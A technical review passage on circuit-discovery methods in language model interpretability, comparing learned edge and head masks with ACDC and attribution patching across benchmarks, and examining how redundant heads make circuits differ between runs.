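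The other rival is edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues proposed as a cheaper alternative to ACDC. It calculates the attribution patching estimate for every edge and keeps the edges with the highest scores. According to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), this takes just two forward passes and one backward pass. The same paper introduced EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients: it averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. With $Z$ points, the score is

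$$(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{k=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{\text{input } k/Z \text{ of the way to corrupted}}.$$

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that EAP-IG finds more faithful circuits than EAP. One reason can be seen with the copying heads, both of which EAP scores at zero. Along the path to the corrupted input, both copies of the name weaken together, so the slope for each head rises from 0 to 1 and averages about one half (if the heads' outputs change in proportion to the input). EAP-IG therefore detects both heads, but its scores don't show that one would be enough.

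### Masks against ACDC in 2023

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods that they adapted for finding circuits. Subnetwork probing, from Cao and colleagues, learns a mask. Head importance scoring ranks components by the size of their attribution patching estimates.

Each method was tested on how well it recovered circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand. Two of these circuits were in GPT-2 Small, one for IOI (naming the recipient of a gift) and one for completing years. The third was in a small attention-only model and completes Python docstrings. Varying each method's threshold or penalty gives a curve of correct edges against false ones. The area under that curve is 1 for perfect recovery and 0.5 for guessing.

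| Task | Replacement value | ACDC | Learned mask | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstrings | Corrupted prompt | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Year completion | Corrupted prompt | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI | Corrupted prompt | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Docstrings | Zero | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |
| Year completion | Zero | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| IOI | Zero | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |

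With corrupted prompts, ACDC beat the mask by a little under 0.05 on every task. With zeros, the mask did worse than guessing. All these runs used KL divergence as the loss. When Conmy and colleagues instead used each task's own metric, with corrupted prompts, the mask was best on year completion (0.812, against 0.461 for ACDC) and head importance was best on IOI (0.836). They conclude that the evidence on ACDC and subnetwork probing is mixed.

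Scoring by edges puts the mask at a disadvantage, because subnetwork probing puts gates on components, and its circuit then includes every edge between the components it keeps. In two small transformers compiled from known programs, with zeros as the replacement value, the mask identified exactly the right components, scoring 1.000, but scored only 0.829 and 0.801 on edges. ACDC scored 1.000 on edges as well. On the three language tasks, however, ACDC was still ahead when components were scored instead of edges, with KL divergence as the loss and replacement values taken from corrupted prompts.

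The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard. Conmy and colleagues warn that the circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones. Bhaskar and colleagues add that their builders ablated parts one at a time and ignored interactions. ACDC automates much the same procedure, so some of its lead may come from that similarity.

Conmy and colleagues ran a second test, which compared methods without knowing the correct circuit in advance. They took a two-layer model with 305 edges that continues repeated pairs of tokens, and compared circuits by size and KL divergence on held-out text. ACDC was slightly ahead for circuits with more than 20 edges. Like Cao and colleagues, they also ran the search on a network with its weights reset. Learning a mask still lowered the divergence when removed parts were set to zero, and to some extent when corrupted prompts were used instead.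 Conmy and colleagues think this suggests that masks are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

### Edge Pruning on GPT-2 Small

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues removed the main limitation of learned masks by putting gates on edges. They compared this method, Edge Pruning, with ACDC and EAP on four tasks, measuring KL divergence on held-out examples.

On the two simple tasks, IOI with a single sentence template and the choice between "he" and "she", Edge Pruning was about level with the other methods at lower sparsity and slightly better at higher sparsity. It was much more faithful than they were on year completion and on IOI with 30 templates. On IOI with 30 templates, an Edge Pruning circuit that left out 98.8% of the edges was as faithful as an ACDC circuit that left out 96.8% and so had over 2.65 times as many edges. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges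 one at a time, or estimating their effects linearly, works well enough when the task is simple.

They also varied the number of training examples for the 30-template task, holding sparsity at about 96.6% and running every method on one H100 GPU.

| Method | 200 examples: KL | Time | 400 examples: KL | Time | 100,000 examples: KL | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | 0.88 | 40,759 s | – | – |
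| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.66 | 43 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.22 | 2,931 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

The gaps in faithfulness are large. If the full model gave the right name a probability of 100%, a circuit with a divergence of 0.25 would give it about 78%. A circuit with ACDC's divergence of 0.92 would give it 40%, and one with EAP's 3.47 would give it 3%. Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, which is lower than ACDC's or EAP's.

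Edge Pruning takes a fixed 3,000 steps with 32 examples each, so extra data hardly slows it down. ACDC repeats its tests on every example, and at the measured rate 100,000 examples would take more than 100 days. Bhaskar and colleagues also describe Edge Pruning as faster than EAP on 100,000 examples, but this probably reflects the implementations. Edge Pruning processed about 96,000 examples in 3,042 seconds, while EAP took four times as long for roughly the same number, even though EAP needs no more computation per example. There is little benefit to running EAP on so much data, since its circuits didn't improve between 200 and 100,000 examples. Edge Pruning's circuits did improve over that range, which is a better reason than speed to use it when data is plentiful.

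The study shows that, at high sparsity, a learned edge mask can greatly outperform a method that uses a single gradient. It didn't test EAP-IG, which averages several gradients and was new at the time, so it doesn't show whether a learned mask outperforms that method too.

### Compiled programs and a 13-billion-parameter model

Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of the two compiled transformers from the 2023 comparison, as ACDC had. This confirms that Edge Pruning can find a known circuit with 10 or 15 edges, but it doesn't show which method is better. Bhaskar and colleagues also scored the components each method found against the hand-made circuits in GPT-2 Small. Edge Pruning did slightly better than ACDC on IOI and slightly worse on year completion.

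The differences between the methods are clearer in large models. CodeLlama-13B, a code model from Meta, has 3.87 million edges, far too many to test one at a time. Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning to ask whether the model evaluates expressions such as "(not False) and False" the same way when given an instruction as when given three worked examples. They trained one mask for each kind of prompt.

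| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with an instruction | Accuracy with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Trained with the instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Trained with worked examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

On the prompts used to find it, each circuit scores within three percentage points of the full model, but it gives the same answer as the full model only about nine times in ten. The two circuits share 653 edges, or 62.7% of the smaller one, whereas two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one edge on average. This is good evidence that the model uses overlapping parts of the network for the two kinds of prompt. The parts aren't identical, though. The circuit trained with the instruction scores 12.75 points below the other circuit on prompts with worked examples, and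 3.5 points above it on prompts with an instruction.

Finding each of these circuits took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours, while a typical run on GPT-2 Small took 45 minutes on one GPU. Bhaskar and colleagues report no CodeLlama circuits found by other methods, so the experiment shows that edge masks can work on a model of this size, but not whether a method needing less compute would have found circuits as good.

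### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark, MIB, to compare methods over a range of circuit sizes instead of judging one circuit from each. They define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{d(C) - d(\varnothing)}{d(N) - d(\varnothing)},$$

where $d$ is the logit difference between the original prompt's answer and the contrasting prompt's answer, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. A circuit that recovers nothing has $f = 0$, and one that matches the full model's preference has $f = 1$. A method supplies circuits $C_k$ that keep a fraction $k$ of the edges, at ten values of $k$ from 0.001 to 1. Two scores summarise the results:

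$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits favour the right answer more strongly, even if they favour it more than the full model does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is best at 0 and penalises a circuit for exceeding the full model as well as for falling short of it, so it is more relevant to a researcher who wants to explain the model.

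The only mask-learning method in the original comparison of circuits was uniform gradient sampling (UGS), Li and Janson's random gate. The table gives CMD for the three combinations of task and model on which UGS could run. The last column is for a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. It measures recovery of that circuit's edges, on the same 0-to-1 scale as the 2023 comparison.

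| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGS (learned mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, path over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, path over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Patching every edge singly | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

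The mask learned by UGS matches the best methods on IOI but falls behind on multiple choice. Mueller and colleagues rate EAP-IG over inputs best overall, and describe UGS as competitive on CMD but weaker on CPR. They find the weaker CPR result unsurprising because UGS trains its mask to reproduce both the helpful and harmful parts of the model's behaviour.

Patching every edge individually measures exactly the effect that attribution estimates, but it did badly outside GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because patching is so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and because the effect of replacing one edge poorly predicts the effect of replacing many. A mask avoids the second problem, which makes its middling scores harder to explain.

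Part of the explanation is probably the way MIB weights circuit sizes. Both integrals run over $k$ on a linear scale, so circuits with under 5% of the edges determine only about 5% of the score. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 2% and matched the full model perfectly from 5% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.03, the same as UGS and all three attribution methods on GPT-2 Small. (The random scores fit this calculation, since a method that recovers nothing until every edge is back gets 0.75.) Edge Pruning beat EAP most clearly at 96.6% sparsity and above, where $k$ is at most 0.034. A method could do badly at those sizes, as EAP did in that study, and still get an excellent MIB score.

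The weighting can't explain the mask's score of 0.20 on multiple choice, because the mask could only get that score if its larger circuits were poor too. A mask trained to be sparse may rank the edges it rejects poorly, since the sparsity penalty pushes all of their logits down together. MIB uses that ranking to build circuits with 10% or 50% of the edges. Overfitting could also contribute, since the task has just 110 training examples, far fewer than the mask has gates.

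### Starting a mask from attribution scores

A shared task in 2025 added eight more methods from three teams to the benchmark's leaderboard. For one of them, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined the two approaches by using EAP-IG to set the starting values for Edge Pruning. Bhaskar and colleagues had left this idea to future work.

They rank the edges in each layer by the absolute value of their attribution scores and convert the ranks into probabilities of keeping each edge, scaled so that on average 90% or 95% of the edges start out removed. These probabilities set the starting gate logits. Edge Pruning then trains for 1,000 steps, a third as many as Bhaskar and colleagues used.

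The sign of an attribution score shows whether an edge helps or harms the answer, but a gate between 0 and 1 has no sign. So after training, Mondorf and colleagues restore the signs, either from the original scores or from the gradient of each gate. They also average the resulting scores with those from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. They report the following results on the private test set.

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen |
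|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG over inputs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Average of the three attribution methods | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Average of all four | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

In all three cases, training the mask gave a slightly worse CMD than the scores it started from. Nearly all of the gain in CPR came from GPT-2 Small, where CPR reached 2.37. This means that the circuits' margin for the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes, was more than twice the full model's, which makes them better at the task but worse descriptions of the model.

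The tuning helps explain this. Mondorf and colleagues chose the settings that minimised CMD minus CPR on validation data. CPR varied by tenths between methods and CMD by hundredths, so they were in effect selecting for high CPR. Tuning for CMD alone might have given different results. They also report no Edge Pruning run from ordinary starting values, so we can't tell whether the attribution scores gave it a better start.

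Averaging the three attribution methods left mean CPR unchanged at 1.59. Including the mask in the average raised it to 1.83 and brought mean CMD back to EAP-IG's level, so the four methods seem to make partly different mistakes.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, see no clear winner among the entries, because the best method depends on the score. The strongest entry on CMD didn't use a learned mask. It discarded edges whose attribution scores changed sign when its designers resampled the training data. It then chose among the rest by integer programming, which optimises the whole selection instead of taking edges in order. Arad and colleagues didn't measure running time, so their results don't show whether the extra training is worth the time.

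### Masks over sparse-autoencoder latents

All of these comparisons use heads, layers or the edges between them, but masks can also select finer units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents an activation vector as a combination of a few learned features, called latents, each of which ideally stands for one concept. In January 2025, researchers inserted four sparse autoencoders into the residual stream of Google's Gemma 9B, about ten layers apart, and trained masks over the latents by continuous sparsification. They replaced each masked-out latent with its mean and used a loss that trained the circuit to match the full model's logit difference.

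The masks recovered more of the model's performance with fewer latents than integrated gradients did on three tasks: predicting the output of short Python programs, subject-verb agreement and IOI. The size of the gap varied. One circuit recovered 95% of the model's performance with fewer than 20 latents. It was small enough for the researchers to see that the model relied on latents that detect repeated tokens to decide whether a dictionary contains a key. They then wrote a prompt that repeated the key in the wrong place, and the full model gave the wrong answer.

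The two methods performed more similarly in the reverse test, which removed the selected latents from the full model and left everything else in place. Removing the latents chosen by either method destroyed most of the model's performance, and integrated gradients was sometimes slightly better. These are interim results from one group.

The Gemma experiment doesn't show whether masks have the same advantage for ordinary neurons. The closest evidence is OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, where learned masks gave much smaller circuits than attribution did. But those models are designed to have few connections per neuron, much as autoencoders are designed to have sparse latents. In an ordinary model, a behaviour may depend on thousands of neurons with small effects. If those effects simply add up, attribution should rank the neurons well, so a mask would improve on it little. A mask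 should help more if the neurons compensate for one another.

### When training a mask repays its cost

The case for a learned mask is strongest when the circuit has to be very small. At 50% sparsity, a method can include many useless edges without missing a necessary one. At 99% sparsity, a circuit in GPT-2 Small has only about 320 edges, so errors in attribution scores begin to matter because each useless edge takes the place of a necessary one.

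Interactions between components strengthen the case for learned masks, because training evaluates each removal in combination with the others. These interactions are more likely to matter on varied tasks, which is consistent with Edge Pruning's large lead when the task has 30 sentence templates and its small lead when it has one. Varied tasks also need more examples, and mask training can use them with almost no extra computation.

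Attribution is much faster for exploring. One run of EAP ranks every edge and so gives circuits of every size, whereas learning a mask normally takes a new run for each size. On 200 examples, ten Edge Pruning runs would take almost eight hours, compared with 21 seconds for EAP. EAP-IG needs more compute than EAP but is still practical. Mueller and colleagues use five points on the path, so the version over inputs takes about five times as many passes as EAP, and the version over activations repeats those steps for every layer. They ran both on a model with 8 billion parameters, where UGS needed too much memory.

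This is enough for many purposes, such as choosing which heads to study by hand or comparing circuits that keep a tenth of the edges. Researchers still use attribution this way. For example, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) first checks that its metric tracks the bias being studied, then applies attribution methods following MIB.

A researcher can also run EAP-IG first to decide whether to train a mask. EAP-IG gives a circuit of the desired size, and testing that circuit on held-out examples takes only a few more forward passes per example. If the circuit's KL divergence from the full model is already acceptable, a mask can improve the result only a little. If the divergence is high but falls sharply when the circuit is allowed several times as many edges, EAP-IG has probably ranked necessary edges too low, and training a mask can correct that kind of error.

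## Redundant components and disagreement between runs

When two heads copy the same name, a mask trained with a sparsity penalty can keep one of them, and the random seed alone may determine which one.

### Two interchangeable heads

Suppose heads A and B supply the same signal, and the task needs one full dose of it. With a sparsity penalty of 0.2 per head, the objective is

$$\max(0,\; 1 - m_1 - m_2)^2 + 0.2\,(m_1 + m_2).$$

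The objective here depends only on the sum of the gates, and every split with $m_1 + m_2 = 0.9$ minimizes it.

| Gates | Task loss | Total loss | Heads left after rounding | Total loss after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 | A | 0.2 |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | A | 0.2 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.19 | None | 1 |

The loss always has the same slope with respect to both gates, so plain gradient descent moves them by equal amounts and preserves the difference between their starting values until one reaches 0 or 1. Gates that start equal end at 0.45 each, and rounding removes both heads. If they start more than 0.1 apart, the higher one ends above 0.5 and its head survives. With starting values spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding removes both heads 19% of the time.

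A binarisation penalty breaks the tie. Write $S$ for the sum of the gates and $\delta$ for their difference. Then

$$m_1(1-m_1) + m_2(1-m_2) = S - \frac{S^2 + \delta^2}{2}.$$

For a fixed sum, the penalty is highest when the two gates are equal and falls as they move apart. This holds for any positive $\mu$. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\delta$ by $1 + 2\eta\mu$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.1$, a starting difference of 0.01 grows until the lower gate closes after about 2,250 steps, and the other gate settles at 0.94. Entropy and the $\ell_{0.5}$ penalty have the same effect, because any strictly concave function summed over two gates with a fixed total is highest when the gates are equal.

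If two heads were exact copies and their gates started equal, the gates would get the same gradient from every batch and stay equal. Real heads are only nearly interchangeable, so noise in the batches usually pushes one gate slightly ahead, and the penalty then widens the gap until one gate is open and the other is closed. The resulting mask is not evidence that only A performs the computation.

### Backup heads in real models

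*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier findings of redundancy in language models. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the IOI task in 2022, found heads in GPT-2 that copy the recipient's name to the output, and backup heads that do little until the main ones are ablated. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described the same kind of compensation as a "hydra effect", in which other components take over after an important head or layer is removed.

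A backup differs from an equal partner, but a mask can't easily tell them apart. Suppose B writes only the part of the signal that A leaves out. The total signal is then

$$m_1 + m_2(1 - m_1) = 1 - (1-m_1)(1-m_2).$$

Setting either head's gate to 1 and the other's to 0 still gives the full signal, so each of the four binary masks has the same task loss whether the second head is a backup or copies all the time. A search can therefore keep the backup and delete the main head. The resulting circuit is faithful, but it describes what the network does when the main head is removed. A researcher can catch this by checking how much each selected head contributes to the answer in the intact model.

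### Causal head gating

Redundancy also makes an open gate ambiguous when training has no sparsity penalty. The gate may be open because the task needs the head, or because nothing pushed it closed. Nam and colleagues designed causal head gating to separate these cases. It puts one gate on each attention head, with zero as the replacement value, and minimises

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i s_i,$$

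where $G$ is the set of gates, $y$ is the target text for prompt $x$, and $s_i$ is the clipped gate logit. A positive $\lambda$ here pushes gates open, the reverse of the usual sign.

The method fits the gates three times. The first fit has $\lambda = 0, so only the task loss affects the gates. The other two start from its result, one with a positive $\lambda$, giving gates $G^+$, and one with a negative $\lambda$, giving $G^-$. Using the same starting point makes $G^+$ and $G^-$ comparable, since two independent fits might have settled on different heads for reasons unrelated to $\lambda$. Each head then gets three scores.

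| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of ablating the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ | Little change |

The paper's first version, from May 2025, gives the irrelevance score as $G^-(1-G^+)$ in its text, but its table has the formula above. The table must be right, because an irrelevant gate moves in the direction the penalty pushes it, so it is high in $G^+$ and low in $G^-$. The formula in the text is large only for a gate that moves against the penalty in both cases.

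To test the scores, Nam and colleagues started from the $G^+$ mask and removed heads in order of each score. The log-probability of the target text fell when they removed facilitating heads, barely changed when they removed irrelevant heads, and rose when they removed interfering heads, until none of those were left. Any heads that could substitute for the facilitating heads were also open in $G^+$, so the fall shows that at least some facilitating heads did something the other heads couldn't fully replace.

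The classification is misleading for A and B, though. When the penalty pushes both gates down, an even split is again unstable, because a penalty linear in the gate logits also favours unequal gates as long as their sum is below 1. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of logit, the gates would balance at 0.40 each, but any small difference grows until one gate closes and the other settles at 0.74. Both gates are high in $G^+$, so the head that stays open in $G^-$ is classified as facilitating and the other, though equivalent, as irrelevant. "Irrelevant" means only that the network can do without the head as long as the other heads left open in $G^-$ remain.

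### The same method with ten seeds

Nam and colleagues repeated the fits with ten random seeds on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using syntax problems, commonsense questions and mathematical reasoning. The share of heads in each role was similar across models. For example, about 26% of heads facilitated syntax and 53% facilitated mathematics, counting a head as facilitating if it scored at least 0.5.

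The heads that facilitated or interfered varied from seed to seed. Across all tasks, 84% of heads did one or the other in at least one seed. The table shows how many facilitated in every seed, with the range across the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten seeds | Facilitating in at least one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

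Requiring a head to facilitate in all ten seeds is a demanding standard, since a head that does so in nine is excluded. If each seed picked 26% of heads at random, about one head in a million would be picked every time, and 95% would be picked at least once. The syntax results show more agreement than this, but they are much closer to random than to full agreement. For mathematics, random picks of 53% would leave only 0.2% of heads in every seed, so the observed 18% to 38% is strong evidence of a stable set. Nam and colleagues suggest that mathematics needs more heads because it is more complex. A task that needs most of the relevant heads also leaves fewer interchangeable ones to choose between.

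Redundancy can't explain all the disagreement. For syntax in Llama-3.1-8B, 68.5% of heads facilitated in at least one seed and 59.2% interfered in at least one, so at least 28% must have done both in different seeds. A spare copy of a useful head does no harm, so these heads must interact in some other way, such as one head cancelling part of another's output. Unfinished training could also contribute, because an irrelevant gate that the first fit leaves near 0 will look like an interfering one if training ends before the positive push opens it.

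Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sparse sets of heads that each suffice for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. To compare their method with activation patching, they fitted 10 or 20 masks per task and gave each head its highest facilitation score from any of them, because a head in one sufficient set may look irrelevant when training finds another. Heads that patching had identified scored significantly higher than the rest. However, taking the maximum over many fits tends to raise every head's score, so a high score alone is weak evidence.

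### Contrastive gating

A variant of the method reduces the freedom to choose between substitutes by training one mask to preserve performance on one set of prompts and destroy it on another. In the two-head example, destroying performance requires closing both gates, so the mask identifies both heads.

Nam and colleagues used this to ask whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has different heads for learning a task from examples and for following an instruction. They took six simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or plural, and wrote each in both formats. For each test they trained the mask on five tasks and evaluated it on the sixth. (The published objective subtracts one complete loss from the other, which makes the two sparsity penalties cancel, so the actual code may apply the penalty differently.)

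A mask trained to forget the example format cut accuracy on that format to zero on the held-out task, often with little damage to the instruction format. Forgetting the instruction format also worked, but the separation was uneven. On plurals, forgetting instructions cut instruction accuracy from 98% to 0% and example accuracy only from 98% to 92%. Forgetting examples cut example accuracy from 98% to 0%, but instruction accuracy also fell to 21%. Nam and colleagues count four of the six tasks where example accuracy held up after forgetting instructions, and three where instruction accuracy held up after forgetting examples, so some heads probably serve both formats.

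### Whether the edges agree

Bhaskar and colleagues' circuits have similar size and faithfulness across 12 seeds, but they may still contain different edges. In the two-head example, a mask that keeps only A and a mask that keeps only B have the same size and loss but no head in common.

Chen, Jin and colleagues compared the edges directly, measuring overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. They trained Edge Pruning with its usual KL loss and with a cross-entropy loss computed only on the task's answer.

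| Task and loss | Average accuracy | Average edges | Lowest IoU between two runs | Edges in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, KL | 96.95% | 499 | 0.340 | 226 |
| IOI, task loss | 98.65% | 320 | 0.064 | 35 |
| Docstrings, KL | 88.25% | 3,428 | 0.344 | 1,570 |
| Docstrings, task loss | 99.75% | 1,749 | 0.109 | 329 |

An IoU of 0.34 means that two circuits of equal size share about half their edges. At 0.064, they share about 12%. For IOI with the task loss, that is roughly 38 of 320 edges, about twelve times as many as two random sets would share. So Edge Pruning runs partly agree on edges under the loss that Bhaskar and colleagues used, and agree much less under a loss based only on the right answer.

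Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that KL divergence creates a false appearance of stability, because matching the whole output distribution forces the mask to keep edges unrelated to the task. The same results can also be read in KL's favour, since more masks satisfy a less demanding loss equally well. A researcher who wants to explain the model's actual output therefore has a reason to prefer KL. The circuits also differ in size, so their overlaps are hard to compare exactly.

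Like learned masks, ACDC can find different circuits in different runs, because its choice between interchangeable heads depends on the order in which it tests them. Chen, Jin and colleagues shuffled the order of heads within each layer and kept everything else the same. On IOI, with replacement values taken from contrasting prompts, the circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 appeared in every run.

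### Forcing circuits apart

The same study also searched for different circuits deliberately. It builds on DiscoGP (Yu and colleagues, 2025), which trains straight-through gates with random noise on edges and replaces removed edges with zeros. After finding a circuit $R$, Chen, Jin and colleagues ran the search again with an extra penalty on reusing its edges:

$$\lambda_o\, \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(s_e),$$

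where $|E|$ is the total number of edges.

On IOI in GPT-2 Small, this gave circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both circuits assigned the recipient a higher probability than the other name on every example, but they shared only 96 edges, an IoU of 4.1%. Chen, Jin and colleagues call this overlap close to chance, although random edge sets of those sizes would share about 46. On eight other test sets, pairs of accurate circuits had an overlap of 5% to 11%.

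They also ran the search 20 times with different starting values and no overlap penalty. The resulting IOI circuits averaged 987 edges and had almost perfect accuracy. Only 20 edges were in all of the circuits, while 6,560 were in at least one. Adding the penalty changed these counts to 11 and 7,382, so the penalty didn't cause most of the disagreement.

Counting only the edges that appear in all 20 runs exaggerates the disagreement, however. If a task used exactly 1,000 edges and each run found all but a random 5% of them, any two runs would have an IoU of about 0.90, but only 36% of the edges would appear in all 20. The actual drop to 20 shared edges is far steeper, but pairwise overlap is still a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on the number of runs.

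Chen, Jin and colleagues explain the variety with a counting argument. If the network is roughly linear around the inputs, each edge adds a fixed amount to the final scores. The number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the number of edges, so many different sets of edges must add up to nearly the same total. For example, if 30 edges each add between 0 and 1 to a single score, there are about 155 million ways to keep 15 of them, and every total lies between 0 and 15. Dividing that range into 15,000 intervals of width 0.001 puts more than 10,000 circuits in at least one interval. If no score moves by more than $\delta$, the right token's lead shrinks by at most $2\delta$, so the answer stays the same when the lead is larger than that. Their theorem needs strong assumptions, including local linearity and no normalisation layers, so it makes the experimental results plausible but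 doesn't establish how common such circuits are in a real transformer.

### A small shared core

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that repeated searches don't converge on a common core. Its 20 circuits for the IOI task differ in nearly all their edges, but the 11 edges they share are enough to answer over 90% of the examples correctly, which complicates that conclusion.

From those 11, Chen, Jin and colleagues extracted a circuit of three edges with 86.7% accuracy. The circuit is a single path from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 of layer 10, then to the output. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two cut it to about 31%.

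This three-edge circuit probably works by counting names. Its path enters the head only through the value input, which determines what the head copies. The query and key inputs, which determine where the head attends, are set to zero, so the head weights every earlier position equally. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the score of names it attends to. The giver's name appears twice in the prompt and the recipient's once, so equal weighting would lower the giver's score more. That gives the right answer, but the intact head attends selectively. If this explanation is correct, the three edges can do the task without showing how the model normally does it.

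Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue that even these three edges are dispensable. When they excluded all three from the search, no circuit for the whole IOI task reached 80% accuracy. They then split the task by the order of the names and found accurate circuits without the three edges for each half. But splitting the task makes it easier, because the recipient is always the first name mentioned in one half and always the second in the other. A circuit can succeed by position alone, without detecting which name is repeated, so success on the halves doesn't show that the edges are dispensable for the full task.

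### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits can have different edges and still compute the answer in the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task. The model sees a sequence of tokens, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. The researchers kept the task fixed and varied how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands plus a mixed sample. They ran ACDC three times for each condition on five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The same question about interpretation applies to learned masks, which ACDC does not use.

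The circuits looked specialised and were larger for rare tokens, but the edges found only with rare tokens improved performance across all frequency bands, which suggests they were not specific to rare tokens. The edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal activations between bands did not break the computation. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits, again with no sign of a functional difference.

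To check that this negative result wasn't due to insensitive tests, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers in which one cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer". In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the same tests found differences in both structure and function. The smallest accuracy advantage the tests could reliably detect on the copying task was about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so they may have missed smaller effects. The tests also did not cover specialisation within components or at particular token positions.

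The two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu, and their results are compatible. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* shows that a task can have more than one faithful circuit, but counting edges can't show whether those circuits use different mechanisms. Finding out would require transfer tests and activation swaps like those in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. A single mechanism for copying tokens also doesn't guarantee a single mechanism for other tasks.

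Such tests need to run exactly the edges the search selected, but many studies keep every outgoing edge from each selected component. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

### Penalising what the removed part can do

One remedy is to require that the network fail at the task without the circuit. DiscoGP does this with a completeness term, which penalises the mask if the edges outside the circuit can still do the task.

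In the two-head example, this term settles the tie by keeping both heads. Suppose it adds 0.5 to the loss when the removed heads can supply the signal, and each kept head adds 0.2. Keeping only A then adds 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, while keeping both adds 0.4. The resulting circuit is larger but includes every head that can supply the signal.

A low score with one circuit removed doesn't rule out an alternative circuit. In the pair of IOI circuits that share 96 edges, 93% of the second circuit's edges lie outside the first. Yet when Chen, Jin and colleagues ran the model with the first circuit removed, accuracy was 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. By the usual standard, that makes the first circuit complete. The 96 shared edges may be essential to both circuits. The tens of thousands of other edges left running may also disrupt the second circuit, which scored 100% with all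 of those edges off.

### Combining several runs

Another remedy is to train several masks and keep only the edges that all of them selected. This removes edges selected by chance, and on IOI it produced a small, accurate circuit. A less strict rule keeps the edges that appear in most runs, which Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend as a practical way to find stable structure.

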